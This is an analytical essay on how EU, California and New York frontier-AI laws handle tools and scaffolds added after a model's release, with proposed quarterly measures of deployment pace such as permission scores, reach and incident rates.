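Tools can also affect whether a model stays exempt. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the European Commission advises such providers to describe its expected tool use. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts behind it later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again. Adding powerful tools that the original notification left out could lead the Commission to reconsider the exemption.

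These guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act's rules on models and will follow its own reading. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

### When an outside developer becomes the provider

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it uses a fraction of the original training compute:

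compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If the original training took 6 × 10^25 operations, an outside firm would become a provider once it used more than 2 × 10^25 operations for further training. A firm that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A fine-tuning run that used 1% as much computation as the original training would take 6 × 10^23 operations, far below either limit, and a scaffold uses no training computation.

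I doubt that a scaffold would meet the underlying test without any training, even if it made a model much more dangerous, though one could argue otherwise. The guidelines treat building a model into a system separately from modifying the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes outsiders as becoming providers only in exceptional cases, when they exceed the one-third limit. The Commission expects few current modifications to exceed that limit.

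### What the Code of Practice requires after release

Providers can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and expressly not to AI systems, but it requires providers to consider the software around a model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

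Before release, a provider must test the model with scaffolding and tools that match its expected use, including products the provider plans to build and known uses of similar models. The tests must also match the skill of the attackers the provider is worried about. The provider then gives the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, a report that justifies the remaining risk and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The provider must also leave a safety margin in case the model's capabilities later increase or the tests underestimated them.

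After release, the provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The examples include access to additional tools, more computation per answer, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems. This requirement covers software changes more explicitly than either Anthropic's or OpenAI's voluntary policy does.

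When the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before it offers the change to customers. It can reuse earlier work that still applies. For changes it didn't make itself, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of them. The glossary supports applying the stricter deadline to new tools, because it treats a model with different tools as a different version of the same model.

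For its most capable models, the provider must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip one if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" haven't changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model is about as safe as one already assessed. Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, including the tools it can use. Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses. It can base these points on user access or affordances as well as on time and training compute.

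These rules still depend on the provider's judgment of what is material. They also concern large-scale dangers, four of which every provider must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, major cyberattacks and mass manipulation. An email connector that leaks one user's messages would rarely matter under either these rules or the company policies. The public may see little of the process, since providers need to publish summaries of their reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

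### OpenAI's summary of its EU commitments

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. Under the framework, a change in how a model is built into OpenAI's products may be a reason to update the report if the change materially increases risk.

OpenAI's six-month rule is looser than the Code's. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. The Code allows that exception only if affordances haven't changed either. If OpenAI gave an existing model access to payment accounts without making it more capable, the Code would require an updated report at the six-month mark unless another exception applied, but OpenAI's wording would not. OpenAI's document is a public summary of a longer framework that the AI Office can read, and the full version may be stricter.

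### "Substantially modified" models in California

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says California is the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The developer's later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

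The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. One company could count only further training, another could also count new tools, and both could follow the law. But each company must comply with the framework it publishes.

The document OpenAI presents as its framework under the Californian law doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified". Its rule on updating reports after a product change applies only to models covered by the EU Act. The document therefore leaves unclear whether a launch such as dots would require a new report in California.

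A developer's report must list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Adding a connector or a payment tool can change both, but the law sets no separate duty to correct the list when that happens. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It is uncertain whether leaving an outdated report online could break that rule.

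California already had a law that applied to whole products. It requires developers to publish documentation about training data whenever they release a generative AI "system or service" or substantially modify one. Even if a new connector counted as a substantial modification, the developer might have no new training data to document.

### New York from January 2027

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it into line with California's law. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

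The New York State Assembly's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of a frontier model and its trigger for new reports. It also leaves large developers to explain how they identify a substantial modification, though they must describe "in detail" how they handle it.

| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the rules | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
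| Change that requires a new or updated report | One that materially undermines the earlier risk assessment, such as new tools | A substantial modification, which the developer defines | The same as California |
| Deadline for a deliberate change | Before customers get it | By the day of deployment | By the day of deployment |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |

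Both states also require a developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The duty to report incidents doesn't depend on whether the model is new, so if an existing model caused a catastrophe through a tool added last week, its developer would have to report it under all three regimes. But the states define such incidents narrowly, and reporting an incident doesn't replace testing beforehand.

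### A new tool for an existing model

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in March with every required report. In June, the developer gives the same model a command line with open internet access and lets it work overnight without supervision. The weights don't change, but the new setup could make the model more useful for cyberattacks.

In the EU, a developer that follows the Code would take these steps:

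1. It checks whether the tests in March covered a command line, internet access and long unsupervised runs. If they did, and the reasons for accepting the risk still hold, it doesn't have to repeat them.
2. If the tests left out something that could materially change the risk, it carries out a full assessment before the launch. The Code suggests at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, so the launch might slip by about four weeks.
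3. It arranges for independent evaluators to take part, unless an exception applies.
4. If the risk is acceptable, it updates its report and launches the feature. It gives the AI Office access to the update within five business days of approving it internally. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or holds the feature back.

In California, a developer's own published framework determines whether adding new tools to a model counts as a substantial modification. If it does, the developer must publish a report by launch day that includes summaries of its risk assessments. If the framework counts only retraining, the developer can launch without a report. The developer doesn't need the state's approval in either case. New York will apply the same test from January 2027.

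### An outside firm's scaffold

Suppose a ten-person firm buys access to the model and, without training anything, builds a scaffold for finding security flaws. The resulting agent finds twice as many flaws as the developer's own product does.

Under the EU's one-third test, the firm does not become the model's provider. It may be the provider of an AI system, and must then follow any rules that apply to the system's purpose. The model's developer keeps its own duties. If the developer learns that the scaffold undermines its earlier assessment, it must reassess the model and update its report within a reasonable time.

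The developer might learn of the scaffold late or never. The Code requires the developer to monitor the model after release and suggests methods such as collecting user feedback and watching software repositories and public forums. These methods could all miss a private tool that the firm uses only for its own clients, although the developer might notice unusual patterns in its logs.

California and New York require nothing from the firm, because their laws impose duties on developers that train frontier models. The developer doesn't need to publish a new report either. Both laws define deployment as making a model available for use, modification, copying or "combination with other software", so the developer already deployed the model for this purpose in March. If the scaffold later contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would have to report the incident only if the model itself had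 also materially contributed to the harm.

### Where compute thresholds miss gains from software

Compute thresholds miss these gains because they count only the operations used in training. For example, a scaffold might give a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on hacking tasks. The model would then perform those tasks like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold. But neither state's law would cover it, because its training compute would still be 3 × 10^25 operations.

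Extra computation used for each answer doesn't count as training compute either. The Code partly compensates by listing this extra computation as a possible reason to update a report, but only for models with systemic risk.

The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error margin of 30%. Many of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 needed so little additional training compute that it would fall within that margin.

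### Whether to regulate models or systems

A rule based on training compute makes it clear which companies it covers. A company can estimate its training compute before it starts, and few can afford to train at the scale the rule covers. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. A small office can get to know that many companies. The drafters also warned that the 10^25 threshold, which was suitable when it covered a handful of models, might soon become unsuitable.

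The European Commission also defends its one-third test as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. California's legislators similarly wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though they acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

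The argument for regulating systems is that risk depends on access as well as on the weights. A system-based rule could cover both an agent that runs overnight and a scaffold built by an outside firm, without regulators having to decide whether anyone had changed a model.

It would also cover products such as custom GPTs, of which ChatGPT users had built more than three million by January 2024. If each required a one-page filing and an official spent ten minutes reading it, the first round would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 280 people. Owners would have to file again whenever they added a tool. Most of these assistants are harmless, so the dangerous few would be hard to find among the filings.

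Lawmakers could exempt harmless systems, but they would need a test for harmlessness, and that test could be as vague as "substantially modified". A narrower rule might cover only systems that can act without approval in particular areas, such as computer security or laboratory work, but it would miss dangers that nobody had thought to list.

I think there is a strong case for using model-based rules to decide who should have duties, but a weak one for using them to decide when those duties should apply again. California's law sets a precise compute threshold for who has duties, but lets each company decide when they apply again.

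### Rules that combine the two

The EU Code already combines the approaches. It places the duty on a few model providers but requires them to consider tools, scaffolds and products, including ones built by others. The ten-person firm has nothing to file under the Code, and the provider can't ignore a new command line just because the weights are unchanged. The main weakness is that the provider must foresee or discover what outsiders build.

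Another method is to have the original assessment account for later changes to the model. A draft of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, took this approach. According to the California Legislature's summary of the draft, a developer seeking an exemption would have had to consider whether its model could gain a hazardous capability, allowing for a margin for safety and "the possibility of posttraining modifications". This would have reduced the need for new filings, but the developer would still have had to guess how much people could improve the model.

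At the federal level, Anthropic has proposed that developers update their system cards "if models are substantially modified". This wording would make national law ambiguous in the same way as California's. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, three federal proposals from late 2026, raise the same problem of how to treat tools that a company adds after release.

New York may be able to settle when new tools amount to a substantial modification without passing a new statute. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the rulemaking power of the state's Department of Financial Services as broad, so the department could perhaps specify this by rule. California has less room to do so. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators amended SB 53 before it passed to remove the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. They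 replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the state's technology department.

Developers can act before either state does. A company could write into its Californian framework that a model is substantially modified whenever it gains a tool or permission that its last risk assessment didn't cover and that could plausibly affect a catastrophic risk. The overnight agent would then need a new report if the March tests hadn't covered it, but a calendar connector would not.

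## Measuring the pace of deployment without counting model versions

Deployment pace is how fast effective capability, access and use grow over time. Counting model releases is the easiest way to judge it, since each has a name and a date, but the count can mislead. Companies choose the names partly for marketing, and a new name doesn't always mean new weights, as with o3-pro.

The use of AI also changes between model releases. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened dots, its always-on agents, to Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Until then, a personal account had generally needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Many more people could now give an agent standing tasks, but a count of model versions would not have included this change.

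### Feature launches weighted by access

Release notes already provide a dated list of product changes. To turn the list into a measure, an analyst can give each permission a number of points and add them up every quarter:

A = points for permissions granted − points for permissions withdrawn

One possible scale gives 0 points for a redesigned menu, 1 for reading public web pages, 2 for reading private data, 3 for making changes the user can reverse, and 4 for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message or making a payment.

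Some entries are easy to score. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the release notes for its business plan, lists a plugin from 20 August that can search a user's text messages on a Mac and send new ones. The plugin scores 4 points. A OneNote plugin that OpenAI (2026) added around September can create and update notes, so it scores 3.

Other entries are harder to score. On 29 October OpenAI (2026) doubled the Work and Codex allowance in several paid plans. This scores zero because it grants no permission, even though subscribers can now give their agents twice as much work. On 16 October OpenAI (2026) retired one kind of connector for organisations, directed them to real-time apps for the same services, and gave some administrators new controls over what those apps can read. Access may have shrunk wherever administrators use the controls, but the release notes don't include figures on how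 many do.

A company could inflate the total by splitting one launch into five entries, or hide a large change by bundling it with small ones. Scoring each distinct permission once, however many entries mention it, mostly prevents this. It also avoids counting a launch twice when it appears in both the consumer and business logs.

The weights remain arbitrary, since nothing makes sending an email exactly twice as important as reading one. An analyst should repeat the calculation with other plausible weights, and shouldn't report a trend that disappears when the weights change.

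### Repeated tests of the same weights

A product can improve without gaining any permission, for example when the company changes how it summarises long conversations. To detect this, a tester can choose one model, fix its reasoning setting and budget, and run the same tasks each quarter in the product as customers then find it:

G = S(m, hₜ) − S(m, h₀)

Here S is the score, m is the model, h₀ is the scaffold in the first quarter and hₜ is the current one.

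ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra come close to this, but they compared two scaffolds at a single point in time. A quarterly series would compare successive versions of the same product, and most gains from one version to the next would probably be much smaller than those ARC Prize found.

Small capability gains are hard to measure. If a model succeeds about half the time, a 3-point difference between two independent runs exceeds the usual 95% margin of error only if each run has at least about 2,100 tasks. Gains of 3 points per quarter add up to 12 points in a year, and detecting a 12-point difference takes only about 130 tasks per run. Using the same tasks in every run reduces both numbers, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. Even then, a tester with a modest budget could report yearly changes with more confidence than quarterly ones.

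The tasks should also be varied. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. They studied differences between models, so the figures don't carry over directly to one model tested repeatedly. Relying on one benchmark is still a problem in that case, because a scaffold change that helps only with web browsing would dominate a series based on a browsing test.

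Companies can tune a product to tasks they have seen, so testers need to keep some tasks private and replace them regularly. The weights may also change while the model's name stays the same, as happened with GPT-4o. A series of test results ends when the company retires the model, unless the tester has run the old and new models side by side for at least one quarter.

### Dividing progress between model and scaffold

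The tester can also use that overlapping quarter to estimate how much of the progress came from the model and how much from the scaffold. This requires four scores, one for each combination of model and scaffold. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 60% | 80% |

The product improved from 40% to 80%. If we change the model first, it adds 20 points (40 to 60) and the scaffold then adds 20 (60 to 80). If we change the scaffold first, it adds 10 points (40 to 50) and the model then adds 30 (50 to 80). The model accounts for half the gain in one order and three quarters in the other, although the four scores are the same.

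The order matters because the two changes help each other. Separately they add 20 and 10 points, which would take the score to 70%, but together they take it to 80%. The extra 10 points are the interaction:

80 − 60 − 50 + 40 = 10

A new scaffold could include a browser that the old model often misuses. If the scaffold and the model are changed one at a time, the gain measured for the second change includes the effect of the interaction between them.

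Averaging the two orders removes this advantage:

- Model: ½ × [(60 − 40) + (80 − 50)] = 25 points
- Scaffold: ½ × [(50 − 40) + (80 − 60)] = 15 points

The two shares add up to the full 40 points, and each includes half of the interaction. Game theorists call this method the Shapley value and use it to divide a group's winnings among its members. It also works for more than two changes. With the reasoning setting as a third, the tester would need eight scores and would average over six orders.

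Splitting the interaction equally is a convention, and a reader may have good reason to treat it differently. Hardy and colleagues treat the fit between a model and its scaffold as useful information for someone choosing a complete system, but as error for someone ranking models. A report should therefore include all four scores alongside the averages.

OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 99.9%. Based on a rough estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol would score 22% in the better scaffold, averaging attributes about 66 points of that rise to the model and 26 to the scaffold.

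Even that division depends on the scale. The scaffold accounts for 28% of the improvement when measured in percentage points, but about 40% in log-odds (the logarithm of the score divided by its distance from 100%), because gains near 100% count for much more in log-odds. Both scales are valid, but an analyst should choose one before seeing the results.

The old model's score in the new scaffold will often be the hardest to get, because companies tend to move customers to the new model when they improve the product and may never offer that combination.

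### Autonomy in real use

Benchmarks measure what a system can do when testers give it a task, but people may delegate much less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured delegation in Claude Code by timing each turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic found that the increase was smooth across model releases. If better models were the only cause, the longest turns should have become abruptly longer at each launch. Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work,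 and that the product itself was improving.

I think this is good evidence that new models were not the only cause, but weak evidence about how much they contributed. Users don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, so a real jump would look more gradual. The longest turns got shorter after mid-January. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, interprets the same chart as showing a rebound with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which would fit a larger role for the model.

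Users also seem to give Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some of the difference in autonomy may exist because people who reach 750 sessions were more trusting from the start.

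Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, use could keep growing for months without a new model or feature. Anthropic compares its longest turns with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that METR measures the time a human would need, while its own figure is the time Claude ran.

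Turn length can also move in the wrong direction. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose one turn in a thousand lasts over 45 minutes, and beginners then double the number of turns without adding any that long. That share then falls to one in two thousand, so the 99.9th percentile falls even though existing users work as before. Following a fixed group of users would avoid this. Faster output causes a similar error. Anthropic's Fast Mode produces output 2.5 times faster, so work that used to take 45 minutes could take as little as 18. A company could also lengthen turns by making its agent ask fewer questions.

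The number of actions per instruction is less sensitive to speed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt led to an average of about 10 actions across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The average was about 5 for novices and 12 for experts, so a change in who uses the product would still distort the measure. The estimated value of the average session, based on what a freelancer would charge for the work, rose by 27%. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. The study left out sessions that run without a person present, which are the most important for measuring autonomy and which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

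Neither measure counts agents working in parallel. If three agents each work for 20 minutes, they do an hour of work, but the longest turn is still 20 minutes. In a note from February 2026, METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff. The person with the largest time savings ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, and the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52.

METR also calculated a time savings factor, the time a task would have taken without AI divided by the time it took with AI. It ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR considers this a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, because people choose tasks that suit the tool and do some work they would otherwise have skipped. The factor also covers only part of the day. Someone who codes four times faster for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, an overall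 factor of 2.5.

Outsiders can collect some of this data without the developer. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, describes how the software analytics company Jellyfish measured turn lengths from its customers' own Claude Code records. Its customers aren't a random sample of users, but a series like this would let others check the developer's figures.

### Growth of the tool supply

An agent can act only through its tools, so the number and type of available tools give an early sign of what people will delegate. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied public tools built on MCP, the common format for connecting models to outside services. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools. Stein searched GitHub and the Smithery tool registry, used a language model to remove entries that weren't real tools, and kept 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

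The supply grew from about 4,888 tools in January 2025 to that total in February 2026. The doubling time follows from

d = t × ln 2 / ln(Nₜ / N₀)

where N₀ and Nₜ are the numbers at the start and end, and t is the time between them. Over 13 months, a 36-fold increase means doubling about every two and a half months. Monthly downloads rose even faster, from 80,000 to 14 million, which means doubling in less than two months.

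Stein also sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Action tools, which change things outside the model such as files or bank balances, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Much of that rise came from general tools that operate a browser or a computer. OpenAI's products show the same shift from reading to acting.

The number of servers that can make payments increased 34-fold, from 47 to 1,578. Tools of all kinds grew by about the same factor, so the increase may only reflect overall growth.

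Downloads are a poor measure of use. They count installations, and an automated system may install the same server each time it starts a new virtual machine. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. He also had to assume that each installation used every tool on the server once. If an agent only searches on a server with one search tool and nine action tools, the data still include nine uses of action tools.

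A rise in the count of public tools may also partly reflect how easy tools have become to write. Signs of AI assistance appeared in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Deployment could accelerate without raising the count, because a single browser tool can replace hundreds of specialised ones and agents may start to write private tools as they need them. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents build their own tools.

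For now, the main advantage of tracking unofficial servers is that they can appear months before official tools. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August.

### Reach

The same permission matters more when more people grant it. For each permission p, reach is

Rₚ = N × fₚ

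where N is the number of weekly users and fₚ is the share who have granted the permission. Reporting each permission separately avoids having to decide how many calendars equal one bank account.

Meta's personal agent Muse shows why the choice of N matters. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* that it runs on Meta's servers and can control a user's email, calendar or health information. It can also make payments through other apps, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026). Less than two weeks after the launch, Meta widened Muse's connections, according to Hutchinson's *Meta expands Muse agent connections, launches Muse for Mac* (2026).

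On a call with analysts on 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, from around the start of October, cites internal data according to which just over 4 million people used Muse in some way each week and just over 3 million gave it at least one prompt. Putting 10 million into the formula would therefore probably overstate reach considerably, though the share of accounts in use can't be calculated from these counts because they come from different weeks.

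The reports don't give the number of users who granted each permission, which is the other half of the formula. If, for illustration, half of 4 million weekly users had connected their email and one in twenty had allowed payments, reach would be 2 million for email and 200,000 for payments. An error in Muse's email handling could then affect ten times as many people as an error in its payment handling.

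OpenAI expanded both access to dots and what dots could do at the same time. The day Plus subscribers gained access, those in the US could also start approving purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots could now also sign in to websites with saved passwords. If the number of users triples and the share who allow payments doubles, the number of users who allow payments grows sixfold. OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses, which could let more strangers send them text.

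Ortiz reports that OpenAI had limited the first release partly because dots need a lot of computing power, and that efficiency improvements made the expansion possible. Some of those improvements were to the models. A system can therefore reach more people because it needs less computing power, even if it does nothing new.

A company can inflate a feature's reach by counting people who have never used it. OpenAI turned dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, so a count of enabled accounts would include employees who have never opened one. Reach should include only people who used the agent in a given week and had the permission switched on.

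### Incidents per unit of use

More use usually brings more accidents, even if each use becomes safer. An incident rate separates the two:

rate = incidents / irreversible actions × 1,000,000

Anthropic provides a rough idea of the denominator. It used a Claude model to analyse 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. The model classified 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human who approves actions. The model couldn't always distinguish real actions from simulated ones.

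Measuring rare incidents requires a much larger sample. If nobody found a single incident among 8,000 irreversible actions, the true rate could still be as high as 375 per million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent service that performs 10 million such actions a month would cause 3,750 incidents.

Dividing incidents by all tool calls, instead of only irreversible actions, would make the rate 125 times lower and could hide a problem, because most tool calls only read a file or run a search. The rate can also fall while harm grows. If incidents rise from 10 to 30 while irreversible actions rise from 1 million to 10 million, the rate falls from 10 to 3 per million even though incidents tripled. Both the rate and the number of incidents therefore need to be public.

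The number of incidents in the numerator depends on how closely a company monitors its agents. A company that starts monitoring more closely will find more incidents and appear to have become less safe, so it should also publish the share of actions it monitors. Companies would also need to share one definition of an incident, since the legal definitions cover mostly catastrophic harm and would leave out a wrong payment or a leaked message.

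Public documents rarely contain enough detail to judge what went wrong. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public papers, benchmarks and engineering notes about agents. It found that 40 clearly described the tools and 37 clearly described monitoring or activity records. But a record that an agent called a service doesn't establish who authorised the call or whether anyone checked the result. Without that information, investigators can't tell a user's mistake from a failed safeguard.

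### A quarterly dashboard

The measures fit in a short table that an independent group could update every three months. The last column gives the best public evidence up to early December 2026.

| Measure | Figure to report each quarter | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Access granted | Points for new permissions, minus points for withdrawals | Dated release notes, but no agreed weights |
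| Same weights, current product | Change in one model's score since the first quarter | Comparisons of scaffolds, but no regular series |
| Model and scaffold shares | All four scores and the average of both orders | Usually at least one score missing |
| Autonomy | Length of the longest turns and actions per prompt, for a fixed group of users | Over 45 minutes in January 2026; about 10 actions per prompt |
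| Tool supply | Monthly downloads and the share that are action tools | 14 million and 65% in February 2026 |
| Reach | Weekly users who have granted each permission | More than 4 million weekly users of Muse; permissions unknown |
| Incidents | Number, and rate per million irreversible actions | A rough denominator, but no matching count of incidents |

Combining the rows into one index would be a mistake. The result would depend mainly on how much weight each row was given, and a rise in one row could hide a fall in another. Comparing the rows is more useful. If the same-weights score is flat while reach for payments doubles, most of the new risk comes from access, and a safety team would learn little about it from another hacking test. If turns lengthen while the product and its permissions stay the same, users have probably become more willing to delegate.

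The dashboard should still mark model release dates on the time axis so that readers can see whether each measure jumps after a release. Anthropic looked for such jumps in its study of Claude Code.

### What companies would have to publish

Outsiders can already score release notes and count public tools, and they can test any model that a company still sells. Most of the other rows depend on data that only the companies hold. To complete them, a company would have to publish:

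- a permanent identifier for the weights behind each product, and the date of every change;
- turn lengths and actions per prompt for a fixed group of users, including sessions that run unattended, with the share of use on each model;
- the number of weekly users who have granted each permission, separate from the number of accounts;
- the number of irreversible actions, the share it monitored, and the incidents it found, with a note on who authorised each action.

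The company would also have to let testers run the old model in the new product for at least three months after replacing that model. An auditor with access to the company's servers could check that the identifiers match the weights in use, without publishing the weights.

None of this requires access to anyone's messages or files. Totals for large groups are enough, and a company worried about competitors could report ranges, such as 1 to 2 million users. Ranges that wide would still show if a permission had spread to ten times as many users.

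Some of the data may be split between companies. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link a business customer's separate requests into a single session, and it cannot see whether the customer's staff review an agent's work afterwards. Outside firms would have to supply this information for the agents they build.

A fixed reporting schedule matters as much as the list of figures to report. Meta chose to announce 10 million Muse accounts, while the smaller count of weekly users became public only because a news outlet saw internal data. If companies had to report the same figures every quarter, they couldn't choose the count that looked best.
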